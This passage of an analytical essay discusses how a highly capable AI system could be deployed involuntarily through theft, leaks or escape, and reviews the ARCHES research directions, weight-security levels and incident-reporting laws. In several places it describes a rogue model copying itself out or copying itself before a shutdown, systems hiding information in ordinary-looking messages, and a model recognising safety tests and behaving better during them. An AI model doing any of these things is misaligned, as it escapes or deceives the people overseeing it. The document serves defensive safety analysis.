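This follows from the definition of prepotence, which compares a system with the humans alive at the time. Suppose a network of automated factories pollutes the air and water. People cope by filtering both, and they could shut the factories down with a few months of international cooperation. After a large war, there might be no filters and no cooperation, and the same factories, at the same output, might be impossible to stop or survive.

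Prepotence also requires effects at least as great as humanity's own transformation of the Earth, and a war among humans doesn't make an ordinary chatbot capable of that. This pathway therefore mainly concerns systems that are already close to transformative and that people have accepted because they can still manage them.

The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant is a partial parallel here too. The war has repeatedly cut the plant off from outside electricity, leaving it to rely on diesel generators to cool its fuel. The plant had always needed cooling, but the war made people less able to provide it. However, engineers could still repair the power lines and the hazard was regional, so the case illustrates growing vulnerability but not the further steps towards extinction.

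Better security would not prevent this kind of conversion, because it doesn't involve theft. The developers would have to design the system for the possibility that humanity becomes weaker after launch, for instance by making it reduce its activity when people lose the ability to oversee it. Critch and Krueger hint at this by including the system's failure to adjust in the scenario.

### How small yearly risks add up

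Any of the release pathways could be unlikely in a given year and still be likely over a longer period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five organisations each hold an MPAI system for five years, and that each has a 2% chance per year of a release. That makes 25 organisation-years, each with a 98% chance of passing safely. If these chances are independent, then

P(at least one release) = 1 − 0.98^25 ≈ 40%.

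Over twenty years the same assumptions give 87%. Cutting each yearly risk to 0.2% brings the five-year figure down to about 5%.

These are chances of release, so they overstate the chance of deployment if no one ever runs some of the leaked systems. If only half the releases led to someone running the system, the five-year chance of a deployment would be about 22%. The number of holders may also grow, because each thief, who is probably careless, becomes another holder by keeping a copy.

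The weakest assumption is that the holders' risks are independent. AI developers share cloud companies, contractors and software, so one breach at a supplier can expose many of them. Fireworks shows how many customers may depend on one company, and in the Mythos case information from one supplier reportedly helped outsiders reach a model through another. In the extreme case, the whole 2% risk comes from a single supplier that all five holders use, and in any given year either all of them lose their systems or none do. The chance of at least one release in five years is then 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%.

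Sharing a supplier lowers the figure because the calculation holds each organisation's risk at 2% and only makes the releases coincide. The expected number of releases is 0.5 in both cases, but with a shared supplier they come five at a time. In practice, the 2% might rise, because a shared supplier is a more attractive target. For an event that needs to happen only once to end humanity, the chance of at least one release matters more than the number of releases. Extra copies would still matter, though, if each gave the system to another person who might run it.

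### Whether anyone could store such a system safely for long

The yearly risk is an input to the calculation. Researchers who study normal accidents and those who study highly reliable organisations disagree about how low an organisation can push that risk. Critch and Krueger contrast the two literatures when discussing prepotent AI in operation, but the disagreement also applies to storage.

The sociologist Perrow developed the pessimistic view in *Normal Accidents* (1984), partly in response to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that serious accidents are normal in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complex interactions between parts let small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling lets trouble spread before anyone can step in. Extra safety devices don't reliably solve the problem, because they add more parts that can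 interact.

The optimistic view comes from research on high reliability organisations by Todd LaPorte, Karlene Roberts and others, who studied air traffic control, aircraft carriers and nuclear power plants. They found organisations that did dangerous work with very few serious accidents. These organisations trained constantly, kept backups for critical tasks, encouraged staff to report mistakes and let those with the most relevant expertise make decisions in an emergency.

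A disconnected disk of weights in a vault is neither a complex nor a tightly coupled system, so Perrow's theory gives little reason to expect an accident with it. But developers keep a dangerous system because they want to do something with it. The team in Critch and Krueger's example is running experiments, which requires computers, staff with access and probably outside suppliers. Perrow's argument applies more strongly the more useful the stored system is for research.

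The reliability research is encouraging about human discipline, but it applies poorly to this problem. An aircraft carrier's crew practises its dangerous task many times a day and learns from small errors. A team guarding an MPAI system might see few small errors, and a single large one could be irreversible. Most of the organisations studied were also guarding mainly against accidents, while AI developers face thieves who adapt to their defences.

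Good safety records are also weaker evidence than they seem. An organisation with a 2% yearly risk of an incident would still have a 55% chance of going thirty years without one. Records from many similar organisations would give a more precise estimate of the risk, but researchers chose these organisations partly because they had done well.

Neither school focuses on the problem of losing track of which copies exist, which happened with smallpox. After eradicating the disease, governments agreed to keep the virus at only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. In 2014, workers clearing a storeroom on the campus of the US National Institutes of Health found six forgotten vials, apparently from the 1950s, and some of the virus was still viable. Nobody caught smallpox from them, but anyone who had estimated the risk by assuming that only two laboratories held the virus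 would have been wrong for decades. Copies of model weights are much easier to make and to forget than vials of virus.

On balance, it seems feasible for a few careful holders to store an MPAI system safely for a few years, but not indefinitely. Critch and Krueger likewise say that trying to operate prepotent AI indefinitely, as safely as a highly reliable organisation, "would seem an unnecessary risk from many perspectives", and ask why people shouldn't instead build beneficial AI that isn't prepotent. That advice comes too late for a team that already has an MPAI system, which would have to decide whether anything it could still learn from the system was worth the risk of keeping a copy.

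## The research proposed against involuntary deployment, and what has been built since

Critch and Krueger link seven of their 29 research directions to Type 1d. Only Direction 28, reimplementation security, is mainly about stopping people from taking a system and changing it.

### Reimplementation security

Critch and Krueger introduce Direction 28 with an employee, Bob, who can make large payments from his employer's bank account. His employer hopes that an outsider couldn't get Bob to misuse this power just by giving him a drug that distorts his judgement. In the same way, a safe AI system should not become unsafe because one person decides to tamper with it. They propose three measures:

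- **Obfuscate code before release.** If people could modify or scale up a system until it threatened public safety, its developers should probably make the code hard to understand before sharing it. The effort should match the risk.
- **Let developers work without seeing everything.** A near-prepotent system might need a large staff. They should be able to run experiments and make changes without read access to the full source code.
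- **Monitor hardware.** Someone should keep a close watch on computers powerful enough to reverse-engineer a near-prepotent system, and in many cases restrict access to them.

For the first two measures, Critch and Krueger suggest program obfuscation, which makes it hard for people using a program to work out how it operates. For the third, they suggest software that detects intruders in cloud data centres. Large stocks of computers outside the cloud might show up in the systems companies use to forecast supply-chain demand.

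Obfuscation mainly guards against conversion, since it applies to systems the public already has. Limiting read access guards against leaks by insiders, who can leak only what they can see. Monitoring hardware could help even after a theft, as long as no one has run the stolen files yet.

The case for obfuscation depends on people needing to understand a system before they can change it. This is often true of ordinary software, but people fine-tune large neural networks even though nobody fully understands their weights. In the emergent misalignment experiments, researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour through OpenAI's fine-tuning service without seeing the weights. To prevent this, OpenAI would have had to restrict who could train the model or what data they could use.

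Critch and Krueger warn that a powerful AI system could use the techniques from Direction 28 to stop all humans from correcting its code, or that AI-based malware could make an infected computer extremely hard to clean. Even without such a system, developers need some way to make authorised repairs to a tamper-resistant model, such as a secret key. A thief could use a stolen key to change the model, and developers who lose the key can no longer repair it. But a key is much smaller than a set of weights, so it is easier to protect.

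Four other directions would support this one. Predictive models of bounded rationality (Direction 5) could help estimate whether hackers have enough computing power to retrain a system, and capacity oversight criteria (Direction 26) could help decide which hardware to monitor. Human-compatible ethics learning (Direction 19) might produce loyalties that are hard to redirect, and self-indication uncertainty (Direction 20) might make a system cautious because it could be running on a hacker's computer. Critch and Krueger concede that limits on hackers' computing power wouldn't protect against designers' mistaken assumptions, which they consider the main source of real security breaches. A system that is uncertain where it is running might also recognise a safety test and behave better during it. If regulators publish a hardware limit, many groups may stay just below it.

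### The other six directions

The remaining research directions that Critch and Krueger link to Type 1d mostly concern what people can see and control once AI systems are running.

| Direction | How it might help against Type 1d | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and explainability | Developers could inspect any AI-dependent software that guards their systems | The tools might speed up AI development, then fail on near-prepotent systems |
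| 13. Rigorous coordination models | Teams with a shared understanding of how groups of AI systems behave could avoid dangerous interactions | AI systems might coordinate with one another and exclude people |
| 14. Interpretable machine language | People could monitor and regulate messages that might turn a deployed system dangerous | Systems might hide information in harmless-looking messages |
| 15. Relationship taxonomy and detection | Developers could find out that their systems were coming into violent conflict, and recall them | Researchers might build complex groups of systems before they understand them |
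| 16. Interpretable hierarchical reporting | AI "middle managers" could write readable reports that help companies spot prepotence or misalignment | Companies might gain more capable systems but assign too few people to read the reports |
| 17. Hierarchical human-in-the-loop learning | People at each level could answer systems' questions and enforce safety rules | Companies might leave people out to save time or avoid accountability |

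Only Direction 1 is aimed at keeping a system from getting out, and it helps indirectly, by checking the security software. The others are most useful against conversion by uncontrolled interactions.

Recall, proposed in Direction 15, is the most concrete remedy. It works only while developers still control the copies and the system is not yet prepotent, so detection has to come early.

Directions 16 and 17 depend on companies wanting oversight. Critch and Krueger hope to make it so cheap that companies gain little by skimping on it. That seems the right aim, but they worry that people in the hierarchy may not want to raise the possibility of a catastrophe that has never happened.

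### Gaps between the remedies and the pathways

None of the 29 directions is devoted to ordinary cybersecurity or physical security, although these are the first defence against theft and seizure. In Direction 21, which is about keeping an oversight committee's discussions secret from the AI system, Critch and Krueger call cybersecurity and building architecture "obvious first-line approaches" that fall outside their scope. That scope is sensible for a document addressed to AI researchers, but as a plan against Type 1d, the 29 directions offer detailed ideas about reports between AI systems and very little about keeping the weights from being stolen.

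Critch and Krueger link shutdown methods (Direction 9) to Types 1b and 1c, and corrigibility (Direction 10) only to Type 1c. A corrigible system cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. Both directions also seem relevant to Type 1d. If a running model tries to arrange its own deployment, corrigibility might prevent the attempt and a good shutdown method might end it. Critch and Krueger note that a powerful system might copy itself before a shutdown takes effect, which resembles the escape they describe under Type 1d.

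Neither a shutdown button nor corrigibility would help much against someone who steals the model, because the thief controls the machine and can choose not to press the button. Corrigibility could even make a stolen model more useful, because a system that readily accepts changes from its creators might also accept them from the thief. If developers try to fix this by training the system to refuse changes from strangers, a mistake about who counts as a stranger could leave the developers unable to correct the system.

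Obfuscation also conflicts with transparency, because it makes it harder for outside researchers to discover that a system is prepotent or misaligned. A developer could give trusted auditors full access and everyone else an obfuscated version, but someone would have to choose the auditors, and each auditor would be another possible source of leaks. Publishing a model's weights, by contrast, lets anyone study the model but also lets anyone retrain it.

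### Security levels for model weights

Security researchers have since filled much of the gap that ARCHES left. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five security levels by the kinds of attacker a developer could probably stop. SL1 is enough against amateurs, SL2 against professional but opportunistic hackers, and SL3 against cybercrime groups and insiders. SL4 is meant to withstand routine operations by the most capable states, and SL5 their top-priority operations. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the report also identifies 38 distinct attack methods and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one.

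The security levels are based on the attacker, which makes them easy to relate to the release pathways. Stopping a criminal gang that wants to resell computing time requires roughly SL3, and stopping a military intelligence agency that wants the model itself requires SL5. But the levels can go out of date. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI models to strengthen attackers who have few resources of their own, so measures that stop a criminal gang today may not stop the same gang with a better model.

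Nevo proposed a national effort to bring American AI systems up to SL5. In May 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* set out a first version of a standard for AI data centres. Developers would still have to adopt the standard and build what it requires.

RAND's security levels concern human thieves. multipliercg's *Securing AI from exfiltration* lists a separate threat, a rogue AI system that copies itself out. Such a system starts inside the defences, perhaps with legitimate access to the company's code, so a high security level doesn't show how well a company would contain it.

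Some measures work against both threats. One is a limit on how fast data can leave the secure network. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and each takes up one byte, so that the weights fill about a terabyte. If no more than one megabyte per second can leave, then

copying time = 10^12 bytes ÷ 10^6 bytes per second = 10^6 seconds ≈ 12 days.

This gives the security team almost two weeks to notice the copying, whether a hacker or the model is doing it. A thief who compressed the weights to half their size would need only six days. The method also works less well if the company has to send its customers a lot of data, since a thief can hide a slow leak in normal traffic.

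### Developers' commitments

By 2025, the largest developers had all made public commitments on weight security. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May of that year, it adopted a stricter security standard that, among other measures, limited outgoing data and required two people to approve access to the weights. Anthropic intended the standard to stop most criminal groups and other non-state attackers, but not a state programme that specifically targeted the company.

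Google DeepMind used RAND's security levels in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended SL2 for models that could substantially help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and SL4 for a model that could fully automate the work of its AI research teams. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required safeguards during development, as well as before deployment, for models at its highest risk level.

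OpenAI's rule addresses Type 1d most directly, because an MPAI system in a laboratory is dangerous before anyone decides to deploy it. Google DeepMind's security levels look low for this risk. If a model that could automate AI research is close to technological autonomy, it would be an obvious target for a top-priority state operation, which SL4 is not designed to withstand.

These commitments were voluntary, and companies can weaken them. Google DeepMind pointed out that one company's precautions do much less good if its competitors don't take them. The risk of involuntary deployment could therefore depend more on the least secure holder of an MPAI system than on the average one.

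### Reporting laws

According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased model weights. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will also require large developers to have cybersecurity against model theft, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*.

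SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but theft of weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Some escapes would therefore be reportable before anyone was hurt.

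New York's amended law has the same condition for theft, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The version legislators passed in June 2025 suited Type 1d much better. It covered theft, inadvertent release and escape of weights whenever the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had been injured.

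The injury condition is a serious flaw in cases of involuntary deployment, because the best time to warn others is after a theft and before the thief runs the model. By the time an MPAI system had injured someone, it might already be unstoppable. A developer could still report a theft voluntarily, but it would have commercial reasons not to.

The deadlines help less than they appear to, because none of them applies to a theft that has hurt nobody. California allows 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger, and New York will allow 72 hours.

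New York will require each incident report to state whether the incident involved internal use of a model, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. That could give regulators some evidence about models the public has never seen. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York also exempts academic institutions, while California has no explicit exemption for them.

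### Obfuscation and tamper resistance

Progress on the techniques that Direction 28 calls for has been slower. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no general obfuscation method can hide everything about every program except its inputs and outputs. Two months after ARCHES appeared, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to build a weaker form, called indistinguishability obfuscation, from well-studied cryptographic assumptions. It makes two equivalent programs of the same size impossible to tell apart in practice, but the early constructions were far too slow for a large neural network.

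Specialised hardware is a more practical substitute. Some recent AI chips can keep weights encrypted in memory while the model runs, so a cloud company's staff can operate the machine without being able to read the weights. This comes close to the second measure in Direction 28, although it protects the weights only as long as the chip is secure.

For models with published weights, researchers have concentrated on making safeguards hard to remove. Tamirisa and colleagues trained models against simulated attacks and reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning (*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, 2024). Later that year, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al.) showed that small changes to the attack could defeat such defences.

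Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data seems to last longer. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed material relevant to biological weapons before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such material, though they could still use the information if it was in the prompt.

That is encouraging for biosecurity, but it doesn't transfer easily to MPAI. Developers can leave out facts about pathogens because most customers don't need them, but customers are paying for the abilities that might make a system prepotent, such as research and engineering skill.

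### Controls on systems already in use

Better security for weights doesn't prevent a system from becoming dangerous where its developers put it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) recommends setting limits outside the model on where people use it, what tools and resources it can reach, and what it may do without asking. It also recommends that operators grant only what each task needs and check whether one failure could spread through connected systems.

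Limiting a model's access is well suited to preventing conversion by uncontrolled interactions, because it doesn't require anyone to predict how the model will change. An assistant that can only draft repair orders for a power grid has fewer ways to cause a disaster than one that can also carry them out. But people will want to grant more access as models improve. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to do so, and warn that advanced systems might persuade poorly informed users to give them more.

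### How long secrecy protects

Even perfect security for weights can't stop another group from building a similar system. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND (2026) extended its framework to the methods and know-how behind AI models and found 44 ways they might leak. Unlike weights, know-how is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and some of it can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Limiting outgoing data also doesn't prevent engineers from taking what they know to a new job.

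The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, roughly indicates how long secrecy offers protection. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index of model capability. Using a different index, yaroslavvb reported in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the lag peaked at almost ten months around December 2024 and has since narrowed to about two to three and a half months.

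Public benchmarks may make the gap between open and closed models look smaller than it is. *How far behind are open models?* estimated the gap at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. These comparisons also count from a closed model's release. The laboratory may have had the model for months by then, and thieves would probably want a model that hasn't been released yet.

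Even if a company perfectly guarded an MPAI system it had built, anyone might be able to download a system of similar general ability within a year or so, if the recent pattern held. The later system might not be dangerous in the same way, since equal benchmark scores don't imply equal prepotence, and its makers might recognise the danger and keep it private. But if someone else did publish an equivalent system after a year, guarding the first one for five years would do little to protect humanity.

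Good security is still worth having, because a delay of a few months might be enough to warn other developers or agree on limits. A longer delay would require governments to persuade or compel other developers not to build or publish such systems. If that fails, monitoring hardware may be the most useful part of Direction 28, since a large model needs powerful computers even when its weights are freely available.
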